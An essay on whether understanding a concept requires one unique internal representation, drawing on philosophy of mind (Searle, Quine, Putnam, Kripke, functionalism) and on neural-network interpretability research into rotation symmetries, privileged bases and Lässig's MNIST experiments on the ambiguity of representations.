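# Whether understanding requires unique internal representations, and why this matters for AGI interpretability

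## What does it mean to say that a system has one internal representation of a concept?

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists all explain intelligent behaviour by appeal to internal representations, which are states inside a brain or a machine that stand for things such as a face, a place in a maze or the number seven. This easily leads to a stronger view, that a system that understands a concept must hold it as one particular state, and that an investigator with good enough instruments could find and read that state. This view combines several assumptions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

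Suppose two people add 47 and 38. One adds the columns and carries a one, while the other adds 50 and 38 and then subtracts three. Both get 85, can explain why it is right, and would see at once that 75 is wrong. Most of us would say that both understand addition. Yet halfway through the sum, the first person is keeping track of a carried ten and the second of a three still to be subtracted, and nothing in the first person's head has to correspond to that three. Whether the two still share a representation of addition depends on what counts as a representation, what counts as the same one, and what understanding is.

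The answer matters for AI because researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, hope one day to check an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, by looking inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to check. If a model can represent a dangerous concept in several ways, finding one of those representations inactive doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept.

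### Representation, vehicle and content

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. It need not have a human name. A representation of a concept is an internal state that the system uses because the state stands for that concept. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state is about. On a road sign warning of a bend, the painted metal is the vehicle and the bend is the content. The vehicle may be a pattern of firing cells in a brain, and is usually a list of numbers in a neural network.

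Many scientists use the word "representation" more loosely than this. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its uses across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement and every layer of a neural network represents the network's input. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, be in a format that later stages could use, or both. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing, whereas later visual areas hold the same information in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, meaning that the state affects later processing or behaviour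 in the right way.

Correlation is enough evidence for Level 1 and successful decoding for Level 2, but Level 3 usually requires an intervention. The fusiform face area, a patch of human cortex, meets all three standards. Its activity carries information about faces, electrical stimulation there produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits some research projects. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Nobody published at a higher level than the one at which they think. Some researchers, then, think about representation at Level 3 but have Level 2 evidence. A definition that includes the words "uses because" needs Level 3 evidence.

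Even good causal evidence can leave it unclear what an internal state represents. A frog's optic tectum, a region of its midbrain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey. Neuroscientists have known this for decades and still disagree about whether the tectum's activity represents food or small moving objects.

### Two notions of understanding

Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort accounts based on this idea into two main families. On ability-based accounts, understanding is a system's ability to draw inferences, give explanations, say what would have happened if things had been different, and apply what it has learned to new cases. On model-based accounts, understanding is having the right things inside the system, such as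 a structure that preserves the relations between the parts of the subject.

Their test case is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who equates understanding with performance on that test has to prefer LOOK-UP. One who holds a model-based view will prefer EQUATION, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. An ability theorist can also prefer EQUATION, because only EQUATION can answer when asked about a time missing from the table.

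Both kinds of account have problems. Test-based accounts rely on scores that can mislead, and it is hard to say how general an ability a finite set of scores reveals. Model-based accounts need to specify which internal properties matter. They also need to address the case of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it, since most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

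If understanding is an ability, any inner arrangement that produces the ability is enough, and whether that arrangement is unique is a separate factual question about how systems happen to be built. If understanding depends on inner organisation, some arrangements, such as a bare lookup table, are ruled out, but more than one may remain. For example, the two people adding 47 and 38 both keep track of how tens and units combine, but they use different steps.

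### Four senses of uniqueness

"One internal representation" can mean any of the following.

1. Determinate content: the state is about one thing and not equally about another.
2. Single internal copy: the system uses one vehicle for the concept wherever it needs the concept.
3. Shared representation: different systems that understand the same thing represent it in the same way.
4. One correct explanation: only one account of the system's internal workings meets the standards of evidence.

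A system can have one representation of a concept in some senses but not in others. For example, a smoke alarm might have two identical detectors, either of which can ring the bell. The designer put each of them there to signal smoke, so the content is about as settled as content ever gets, and every alarm off the production line is the same, so the representation is shared. But each alarm has two vehicles for that content, and there may also be two correct explanations of how it works. If an explanation only has to name a set of parts that suffices to ring the bell when there is smoke, one that mentions only the left detector is correct, and so is one that mentions only the right. Under a stricter standard, such as listing every part that can contribute, only one explanation is correct. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends partly on the standard we use.

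The frog fails a different condition on the list, determinate content. Suppose that a single group of cells triggers the snap in every frog, and that physiologists agree on one wiring diagram. The other conditions then hold, but no one can tell from the diagram whether the cells represent food or moving specks.

One pocket calculator might store numbers in binary and another digit by digit in decimal. Each keeps its running total in one place, what the total stands for is clear, and an engineer can give one full account of each machine. Whether the two machines share a representation depends on how finely we describe them, since both have a register for the running total but encode it differently. How coarse a description can be before "the same representation" becomes an empty phrase is a question that can be stated exactly for neural networks.

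### Inside a neural network

The basic unit of an artificial neural network, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The activations of a layer, written in order, form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good, without anyone deciding in advance what each neuron will do.

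Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each word or piece of a word, and successive blocks add their results to it. Attention blocks carry information from one position in the text to another. The other blocks, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately and contain the units usually called the model's neurons.

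A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, and researchers often treat it as a direction in activation space. The dot product of the activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Directions became popular because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Sparse autoencoders are tools for separating these overlapping features.

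A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer holds that information in an accessible format, which is Level 2 evidence. To reach Level 3, researchers intervene: they add or remove a direction, or paste in activations from another input, and check whether the output changes as it should. They may also look for a circuit, which is a part of the network's computation that suffices for a given behaviour. None of these methods can show by itself that a representation is unique. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may also produce refusal and that this direction may be only part of the mechanism.

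### Turning the axes

A layer of two neurons could hold a concept as the vector *h* = (1, 0), and the next stage could apply the weights *w* = (3, 1), giving an output of 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. If we rotate both vectors by 90 degrees, which sends any (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), the concept becomes (0, 1) and the weights become (−1, 3). The second neuron now carries the concept instead of the first, but the output is still −1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. A rotation of 45 degrees would spread the concept evenly over both neurons and also leave the output at 3. In general, (*Rh*) · (*Rw*) = *h* · *w* for any rotation *R*, because the dot product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and a rotation changes neither.

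The argument carries over to a whole layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives it for a network without nonlinearities, *f*(*x*) = *xW*₁*W*₂. Inserting a rotation after *W*₁ and its inverse before *W*₂ leaves every output unchanged, so it makes no sense to ask which neuron in such a network represents the concept. It is more sensible to treat all the rotated versions as one equivalence class, a set of descriptions that differ in form but agree on everything relevant to the purpose.

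A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. Suppose the two totals before a ReLU are (0, 1). The ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the weights (3, 1) give an output of 1. Rotating the totals by 90 degrees first gives (−1, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no choice of weights can then produce an output of 1. The same rotation moves a concept at (1, 0) to (0, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so only the concept at (0, 1) is lost.

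Two kinds of change still leave the output at 3. The neurons can swap places along with their weights, so that activations (0, 1) and weights (1, 3) give 3. A neuron's activation can also double while the weight applied to it halves, so that activations (2, 0) and weights (1.5, 1) give 3. Rescaling works because ReLU(*αz*) = *α* ReLU(*z*) for every positive *α*, a condition that *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states for nonlinearities in general. The equation fails for negative *α*. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed that reordering, positive rescaling and combinations of the two are the only invertible linear changes before a ReLU layer that an invertible linear change after it can match. With the S-shaped logistic function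 in place of ReLU, only reordering works.

They also tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed the features at one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In another experiment, they counted how many axes of a larger image network matched a concept that people recognise. Rotating the axes lowered the count where a ReLU acted on the layer, but not in networks that had no nonlinearity at that point. The neuron axes under a ReLU are thus a real feature of the computation, which researchers call a privileged basis. Still, networks that start from different random weights differ in ways these symmetries don't cover, so they are not simply reorderings of each other.

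A privileged axis need not have a single meaning, and researchers dispute how many neurons in language models have one. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. These percentages depend on what counts as one job or one concept, as Cammarata grants, so they cannot by themselves settle how determinate a neuron's content is.

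The residual stream is a different case, because no nonlinearity acts on it axis by axis. In principle one can rotate the whole stream and absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights, so one would expect its axes to be arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes an exception for designs that rescale each axis separately. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes are arbitrary in 12 language models. They fed the same 627 sentences to pairs of models, matched each axis of one model to the best-correlated single axis of the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They then repeated this after a random rotation. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that appeared in every pair. The models' own axes also matched human brain responses to the sentences better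 than randomly rotated axes did. But the best rotation the team could find beat the original axes on every comparison, by a wide margin when the target was another model or a linguistic feature.

Training seems to produce most of the effect. In pairs of models that differed only in their random start and the order of their training data, the advantage of the original axes was about 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this advantage may come from Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, which gives the axes a special role even where the network's design does not.

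## Can internal structure alone settle what a state is about?

The eight bits 01000001 can stand for the number 65, the capital letter A or the brightness of a dark grey pixel. Nothing in the bits determines which reading is correct, so the program that opens the file has to supply one. A thought about a rabbit seems different, because the thinker knows what it is about without a program to interpret it. This contrast suggests an argument against machine understanding: a system understands something only if its states have determinate content, a computer's states have no such content of their own, and so a computer understands nothing.

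The argument assumes both that content is determinate and that it has to come from inside the system. A ten-pound note is worth exactly ten pounds, but its value depends on a bank and on the people who accept it, so a chemist couldn't work it out by analysing the paper and ink. The content of a brain state, or of a neuron in a network, might depend on the outside world in the same way.

### The Chinese Room and the content of experience

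*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that a program cannot supply content. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, identifying them by shape alone. To the people outside, the symbols they pass in are questions and the symbols he returns are answers, as good as a native speaker's. Yet he runs the program without understanding Chinese, so running it cannot be enough for understanding Chinese.

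Searle argues that a program has syntax, which is a set of rules about shapes, but no semantics. On his view, a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. A simple circuit shows how syntax can fail to determine content. Suppose it outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true" and 0 volts for "false", the circuit computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If the labels are swapped, the same circuit computes OR, because the output is false only when both inputs are false. Searle's conclusion is stronger, since he thinks uninterpreted symbols have no meaning at all, rather than several meanings at once.

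Many critics reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a larger system, which does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Some critics suggest that a subsystem of the man would understand it. Searle replies that the subsystem would know only that one squiggle follows another, but this is the claim that his critics dispute.

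Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the story is persuasive because it relies on an outdated picture of AI. The rulebook has a human author, never changes, and treats each symbol as an isolated item. Neural networks learn their own rules and place related items near one another in activation space. One of Kim's examples is a network that developed an internal map of the Othello board after training only on lists of legal moves. These differences weaken the intuition, but they do not answer the argument about syntax, because a trained network is still a set of formal operations on numbers. Kim grants that a system can track the structure of something without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

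Theories of consciousness can also support the idea that content is internal. Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, defends narrow representationalism, the view that what an experience is like amounts to its representing a certain content in a certain way, and that this content depends only on the subject's internal state. An exact internal duplicate of the subject would therefore share the content, whatever its surroundings. One of his arguments is that if the content of colour experience depended on the environment, a gradual change of environment could take someone from representing red to representing green, with a period in between when the state represented both equally. It is hard to say what that period could be like for the person.

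Even if this works, it isn't enough to support the argument against machine understanding. Chalmers is discussing perceptual experience, and he accepts that unconscious states can represent things too. He also accepts that many beliefs have content that depends on the environment, in addition to any narrow content. His view leads to a requirement on understanding only if we add that understanding is conscious or that it gets its content the way experience does.

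### Four arguments that content is underdetermined

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The question helps only if the linguist has already translated the native word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", a yes is compatible with "undetached rabbit part". A change in one translation can always make up for a change in another. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts that Quine agreed any practical linguist would choose "rabbit", on the maxim that short words tend to refer to whole, enduring objects that move against a background. But he denied that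 this choice has any objective basis, and held that nothing about the speakers makes one translation right.

Quine looked only at behaviour, but Hilary Putnam's permutation argument suggests that looking inside the speaker's head would not settle what their words refer to either. In a tiny world that contains a cat called Tibbles, a mat and a cherry, we can reassign the words so that "Tibbles" refers to the cherry, "the mat" refers to the cat, and "the cherry" refers to the mat. We also reinterpret "on" so that it holds between two things exactly when the original relation holds between the things they replaced. "Tibbles is on the mat" now means that the cherry stands in this new relation to the cat, which is true because the cat is on the mat. If we reinterpret any other predicates in the same way, every other sentence keeps its truth value too.

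Such a trick can still work when the world changes. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe how Putnam showed this with two invented words. In any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats. In all other situations both apply to quarks, and no quark is ever on a quark. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the situations in which a cat is on a mat, so even a complete account of when each sentence is true does not fix what its words refer to. Putnam did not believe that reference is this indeterminate. He used the result to attack a form of realism that seemed to imply that it is, as Tim Button's summary in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains.

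Rotating a network's activations changes its internal states but preserves the computation. Putnam's permutation instead changes what the states stand for. Because the states themselves stay the same, no experiment on them could detect the change.

Saul Kripke developed an argument about rules from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Suppose that someone has added many pairs of numbers, but never a pair that included a number as large as 57. Define "quus" as the function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit quus as well as plus. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant quus, so the right answer is 5. The sceptic does not doubt the person's memory and lets us appeal to any fact about the person's mind or behaviour. The challenge is to name the fact that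 makes it true that the person meant plus rather than quus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the candidates Kripke considers and rejects for what makes a person mean plus rather than quus. A general rule, such as a method of counting out two heaps, fails because the sceptic can give its words a deviant reading too. A disposition to give the sum fails because it doesn't extend to numbers too large for a human being to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions don't always match the answer they should give, which is what a rule is supposed to determine.

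A neural network accepts only finitely many inputs, so an engineer could in principle list all its answers. But if the list gave 5 for 68 + 57, the engineer couldn't tell from it whether the network was adding and got this sum wrong or was computing quus and got it right. Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the argument uses only general features of content, so it applies to anything with content, whether or not it is a mind.

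In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the unobservable world. Suppose all we know about three hidden things is that some relation holds between two of them and that neither bears it to the third. Take any three things, such as Paris, a spoon and the number nine, and define a relation that holds between Paris and the spoon and between no other pair. These things now have the required structure. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes the general theorem that the members of any collection stand in relations with any structure you like, provided there are the right number of them. Learning only that some relation with a given structure exists therefore tells us little more than how many things there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) notes that we can avoid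 this result by saying which relation we mean, but that goes beyond describing structure.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes a milder reading, on which we know the structure of particular relations, not just that some relations have that structure. We would then know how the objects are related, but this would not identify them.

### If human thoughts are indeterminate too

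All four arguments apply to people as well as machines, and Quine accepted this. As Hossein Khani explains in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Quine held that indeterminacy starts with one's own language, so what an English speaker means by "rabbit" is no more settled than what "gavagai" means.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks understanding requires determinate content. If the arguments succeed, no human thought has determinate content, yet people understand rabbits and addition, so understanding cannot require it. If the arguments fail, something does settle what human thoughts are about, and a critic of machine understanding has to say what it is and show that machines lack it. Either way, the critic cannot show that a network lacks understanding just by pointing out that its states can be interpreted in several ways.

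One could avoid the problem by denying that people understand anything, but that would mean giving up a great deal. Soames points out that if Quine is right, Soames can no longer accept as true his own belief that his son often referred affectionately to a pet rabbit called Bigwig. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything self-defeating, and *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015) likewise describes it as apparently self-refuting, since a person who asserts it must mean something by it. This objection is weaker against Quine, who can say that his words have several equally good interpretations and that his thesis is true on all of them.

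Others argue that the arguments fail because each of us knows what we mean. According to Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Searle takes Quine's result to refute Quine's own assumption that meaning is a matter of dispositions to verbal behaviour. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, adds that the mere possibility that people mean "undetached rabbit part" deserves no more weight than the possibility that the next electron will have a positive charge. These replies make it more plausible that there is a fact about what people mean, but they leave open what that fact consists in. They are also of little use to someone examining a machine, because if a language model outputs the statement that it means rabbits, the content of that statement is also in question.

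A compromise is possible because indeterminacy comes in degrees. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) distinguishes radical indeterminacy, where "cat" might as well refer to cherries, from a moderate kind, where the rival interpretations have much in common. Lewis's example of the moderate kind, taken from Hartry Field, is Newton's word "mass". Relativity theory distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and nothing Newton said or thought picks out one of them. Yet it would be strange to deny that Newton understood mass. Similarly, we can explain a frog's behaviour towards flies without settling whether its brain represents food or small moving objects. If understanding requires determinate content at all, it plausibly requires only enough to exclude radically different interpretations, not exactly one correct interpretation.

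### Naturalness, causes and history

To rule out an interpretation about cherries, a theory has to say how the facts about a system determine its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* notes that listing those facts is not enough, because without some principle one can map them onto contents in any way.

Putnam objects to any such principle. Suppose a philosopher says that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat". Putnam replies that this is just more theory. We can add the sentence to our other beliefs, and a permutation that also reinterprets the word "causes" will make it true along with the rest. Lewis answers that the proposal requires an interpretation to assign to "cat" the things that actually cause people to say it, not merely to make the philosopher's sentence true. If causes fix reference, they do so whether or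 not anyone can describe how in words a sceptic will accept.

Lewis prefers a different constraint, naturalness. Most collections of things are arbitrary, such as the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and someone's left shoe. A minority follow real similarities and differences, and these are the most eligible referents for our words. Eligibility is a matter of degree. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, followed by green things and then "grue" things (green until some date and blue afterwards). The right interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of the speaker's beliefs. Cats are more eligible than cats\*, and a similar argument favours plus over quus.

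Kripke considered the reply that we mean plus because it is simpler, and rejected it. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but it presupposes that there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about. Naturalness is meant to help constitute that fact. However, appealing to naturalness requires accepting an objective ranking of properties, and the ranking may not settle close cases. It clearly places cats above cats\*, but it is less clear that it places food above small dark moving things.

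Causal theories tie a state's content to the things that produce it. They are called externalist because they make content depend partly on things outside the system. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, argued that two people in the same psychological state can refer to different things. In his example, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. A person on Earth who thinks about water is thinking about H₂O, while a duplicate on Twin Earth in the same internal state is thinking about XYZ.

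A purely causal theory has trouble with error. If a cow on a dark night makes someone think "horse", the theory seems to imply that the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night". Jerry Fodor replied that cows cause the thought only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows did not. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed instead to functions, which in living things come from evolution or learning. A beaver's tail slap represents danger because other beavers respond by diving, which helps them survive when there is danger. The slap still represents danger when it is a false alarm. In a neural network, training could play a similar role. An output neuron would stand for the digit seven because training adjusted the weights until images of sevens activated it.

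Searle considered a version of the causal theory in which the computer is inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He replied that the man in the room could do the robot's computing too. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the limbs, but he would know none of this. This reply is a stronger objection to the claim that causal links are enough for understanding than to the claim that they fix content. Content can be determinate even when there is very little understanding. For example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" to refer to elms, because they got the word from people who can tell them apart.

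How a system uses a state further narrows what the state could be about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information to behave reliably in relation to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the printer's ink, but someone navigating with it uses only the information about the streets. Yetman leaves open exactly how content is determined, and these conditions don't always determine which of two things a state represents. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together, so a system that responds reliably to one also responds reliably to the other.

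Naturalness is a property of the things a state might be about, while causes and training histories link the state to its surroundings. If a theory based on any of these is right, someone who knows every weight in a network, but nothing about its inputs or training, does not yet know what its states stand for.

### Reading digits from the pattern of connections

Some philosophers hold that a state's content could come from its relations to the system's other states. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tests this idea experimentally. It starts from the contrast between bit strings and experience, and defines a representation's ambiguity as the conditional entropy *H*(*I*|*R*), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about the interpretation *I* given the representation *R*. If an output neuron could equally well stand for any of ten digits, its ambiguity is log₂ 10,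 or about 3.3 bits. If *R* leaves only one possible interpretation, the ambiguity is zero.

Lässig built small networks to classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then two layers of 50 neurons, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. He made 1,000 networks by each of three methods, with a different random start each time. The first group was left untrained, the second had standard training, and the third was trained with dropout, which switches off a random 20 per cent of the middle-layer neurons at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. The two trained groups were almost equally good at recognising digits.

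Lässig then shuffled the output neurons, so that their order could not identify them, and tried to work out which digit each one stood for. Each output neuron has a vector of 50 incoming weights. He calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and put the results in a ten-by-ten table. As a reference, he averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons he had already labelled. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the neurons and chose the one that made the network's table most like the reference.

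For networks trained with dropout, this method identified every neuron correctly. For standard networks it was right 38 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. In the dropout networks the correct order matched the reference much better than any other, while in the standard networks many wrong orders matched almost as well. Lässig trained a second network to identify neurons from the tables, using 800 networks for training and 200 for testing. It was right about 75 per cent of the time on dropout networks and 25 per cent on standard ones. Its accuracy fell substantially when it was given only the target neuron's own similarities and not those among the other neurons. The first method's perfect score comes from only ten test networks, and a method that fails on one network in ten would get all ten right about a third of the time. But both methods were much more accurate on dropout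 networks than on standard ones.

With only two output neurons, accuracy fell to chance because swapping the neurons leaves the table of similarities unchanged. Each neuron's vector has similarity 1 with itself, and the similarity between the two vectors is the same in either order, so no method could tell from the table which neuron is which. Three neurons can be enough. If the similarity is 0.5 between the neurons for 4 and 9, 0.4 between those for 9 and 7, and 0.1 between those for 4 and 7, every reordering changes the table. If two of these numbers were equal, one pair of neurons could be swapped without changing it. A pattern of similarities can identify all its members only if every reordering changes it, and larger patterns are more likely to meet this condition. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons, up to the full ten.

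The ranking was reversed for the inputs, so dropout does not make a network less ambiguous in every respect. A reader network estimated how far each input neuron's pixel lay from the centre of the image. Its estimates accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in this distance in standard networks but only 70 per cent in dropout networks. Lässig leaves the reason for this difference open.

### What the labels add

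Lässig concludes that relational structure can determine what a neuron represents, but his matching method uses reference networks with labelled neurons. Without the labels, it would show, for example, that the fourth neuron in one network corresponds to the seventh in another, but not that either neuron represents a digit.

The same conclusion follows from Putnam's permutation. If we shift every label by one in both the reference and test networks, the neurons that respond to sevens carry the label "eight". The similarities stay the same and the method still scores 100 per cent, because the structure fits the shifted labels exactly as well as the original ones.

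The definition of ambiguity has a similar gap. To calculate *H*(*I*|*R*), we need to know how often each structure goes with each interpretation, which requires some prior way of telling which interpretation is correct. Here the training labels provide the correct interpretation. *H*(*I*|*R*) therefore measures how well structure predicts content among networks whose content we already know, but it can't establish whether structure is what gives them that content.

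The choice of training method also doesn't seem to change what the output neurons are about. A standard network recognises sevens about as well as a dropout network, and both learned from the same labelled images. On a causal or historical theory, the standard network's output neuron for seven is just as determinately about sevens. The 38 per cent figure reflects similarities among standard networks' output neurons that are too variable, or too close together, for the method to line the networks up. How much structure separately trained networks share is a different question from what their neurons are about.

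Lässig anticipates the complaint that his method is an external decoder. He replies that it discovers a pattern that is really there, unlike a file format, which people choose, and that it also works between networks with different numbers and sizes of middle layers. That is a good answer to the charge that the match is arbitrary, but it doesn't explain what makes the labels correct. He grants that he measured *H*(*I*|*R*, *C*), the ambiguity that remains once the context *C* is known. That context includes the dataset and the kind of thing to decode. He hopes that a universal decoder could infer the context too, and reports that a reader network could tell from the output weights alone whether a dropout network had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. But that reader chose between two known datasets after training on labelled examples of both, so a universal decoder would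 need labelled examples of everything it could recognise.

A better test would compare the table directly with the world, without labelled networks. Handwritten 4s look like 9s, for example, so one could measure how alike the digits look and search for the order of neurons that best fits those measurements. Kim distinguishes similarity between two models from correspondence between a model and the world, and treats the first as indirect evidence for the second because the world is the most likely common cause of the similarity. A successful direct match would be stronger evidence, but it would still depend on the experimenter's decision to compare the table with digits and their visual likeness. If any objects and any relation were allowed, Newman's theorem would guarantee a perfect match with any ten things. To rule out such matches, one has to appeal to naturalness or to the images that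 shaped the network, and neither is part of the network's internal structure.

If people in some country used the shapes of our ten handwritten digits as letters, someone there could train a network to read them. Given the same images, starting weights and order of training as one of Lässig's networks, it would end up with exactly the same weights. The neuron that stands for seven in his network would stand for a letter in theirs, but his method would still label it as seven.

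## Can two systems understand the same thing by different internal means?

Two networks with identical weights can have states that stand for different things, such as digits and letters. It also seems possible for two systems to work differently inside and still understand the same thing. Philosophers discuss this possibility as multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical states can realize the same mental state. If the thesis holds for understanding, systems that understand the same thing need not share a representation of it.

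### From brain states to causal roles

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state, so that pain, for example, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. The theory implies that all creatures in pain, on any planet, are in the same physical and chemical state. Yet an octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike a mammal's, can presumably be hungry or in pain. Putnam thought one clear counterexample would refute the theory.

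Putnam's alternative was functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Hunger, roughly, is the state that a lack of food causes and that leads an animal to eat when it believes food is within reach. Putnam called two systems functionally isomorphic if the states of one can be matched with the states of the other in a way that preserves the causal relations among them. A computer made of cogs and wheels can be functionally isomorphic to an electronic one.

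Jerry Fodor argued that sciences such as psychology and economics can have laws of their own that don't reduce to physics. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, banknotes, shells or entries in a ledger. A physical description of all these things would be a long and open-ended list, and no law of physics is about the things on that list.

Functionalism still requires some shared representation, since two systems in the same mental state must have the same functional organisation even if they are made of different matter. In 1988, Putnam turned his own argument against functionalism, claiming that different functional organisations can realise the same mental state. For example, a botanist and a child can both believe that the tree outside is an oak, although the botanist draws dozens of conclusions from this belief that the child doesn't.

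### Differences that depend on the grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the octopus argument compares psychology and brains at different levels of detail. If we ask only whether hunger makes an animal look for food, people and octopuses are alike, but so are their nervous systems, since each has some mechanism that detects a lack of food and starts a search. If we look more closely, both their nervous systems and their hunger differ. A hungry person might book a table at a restaurant, for example. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, and learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which would be strange if the same function could occur in any kind of tissue.

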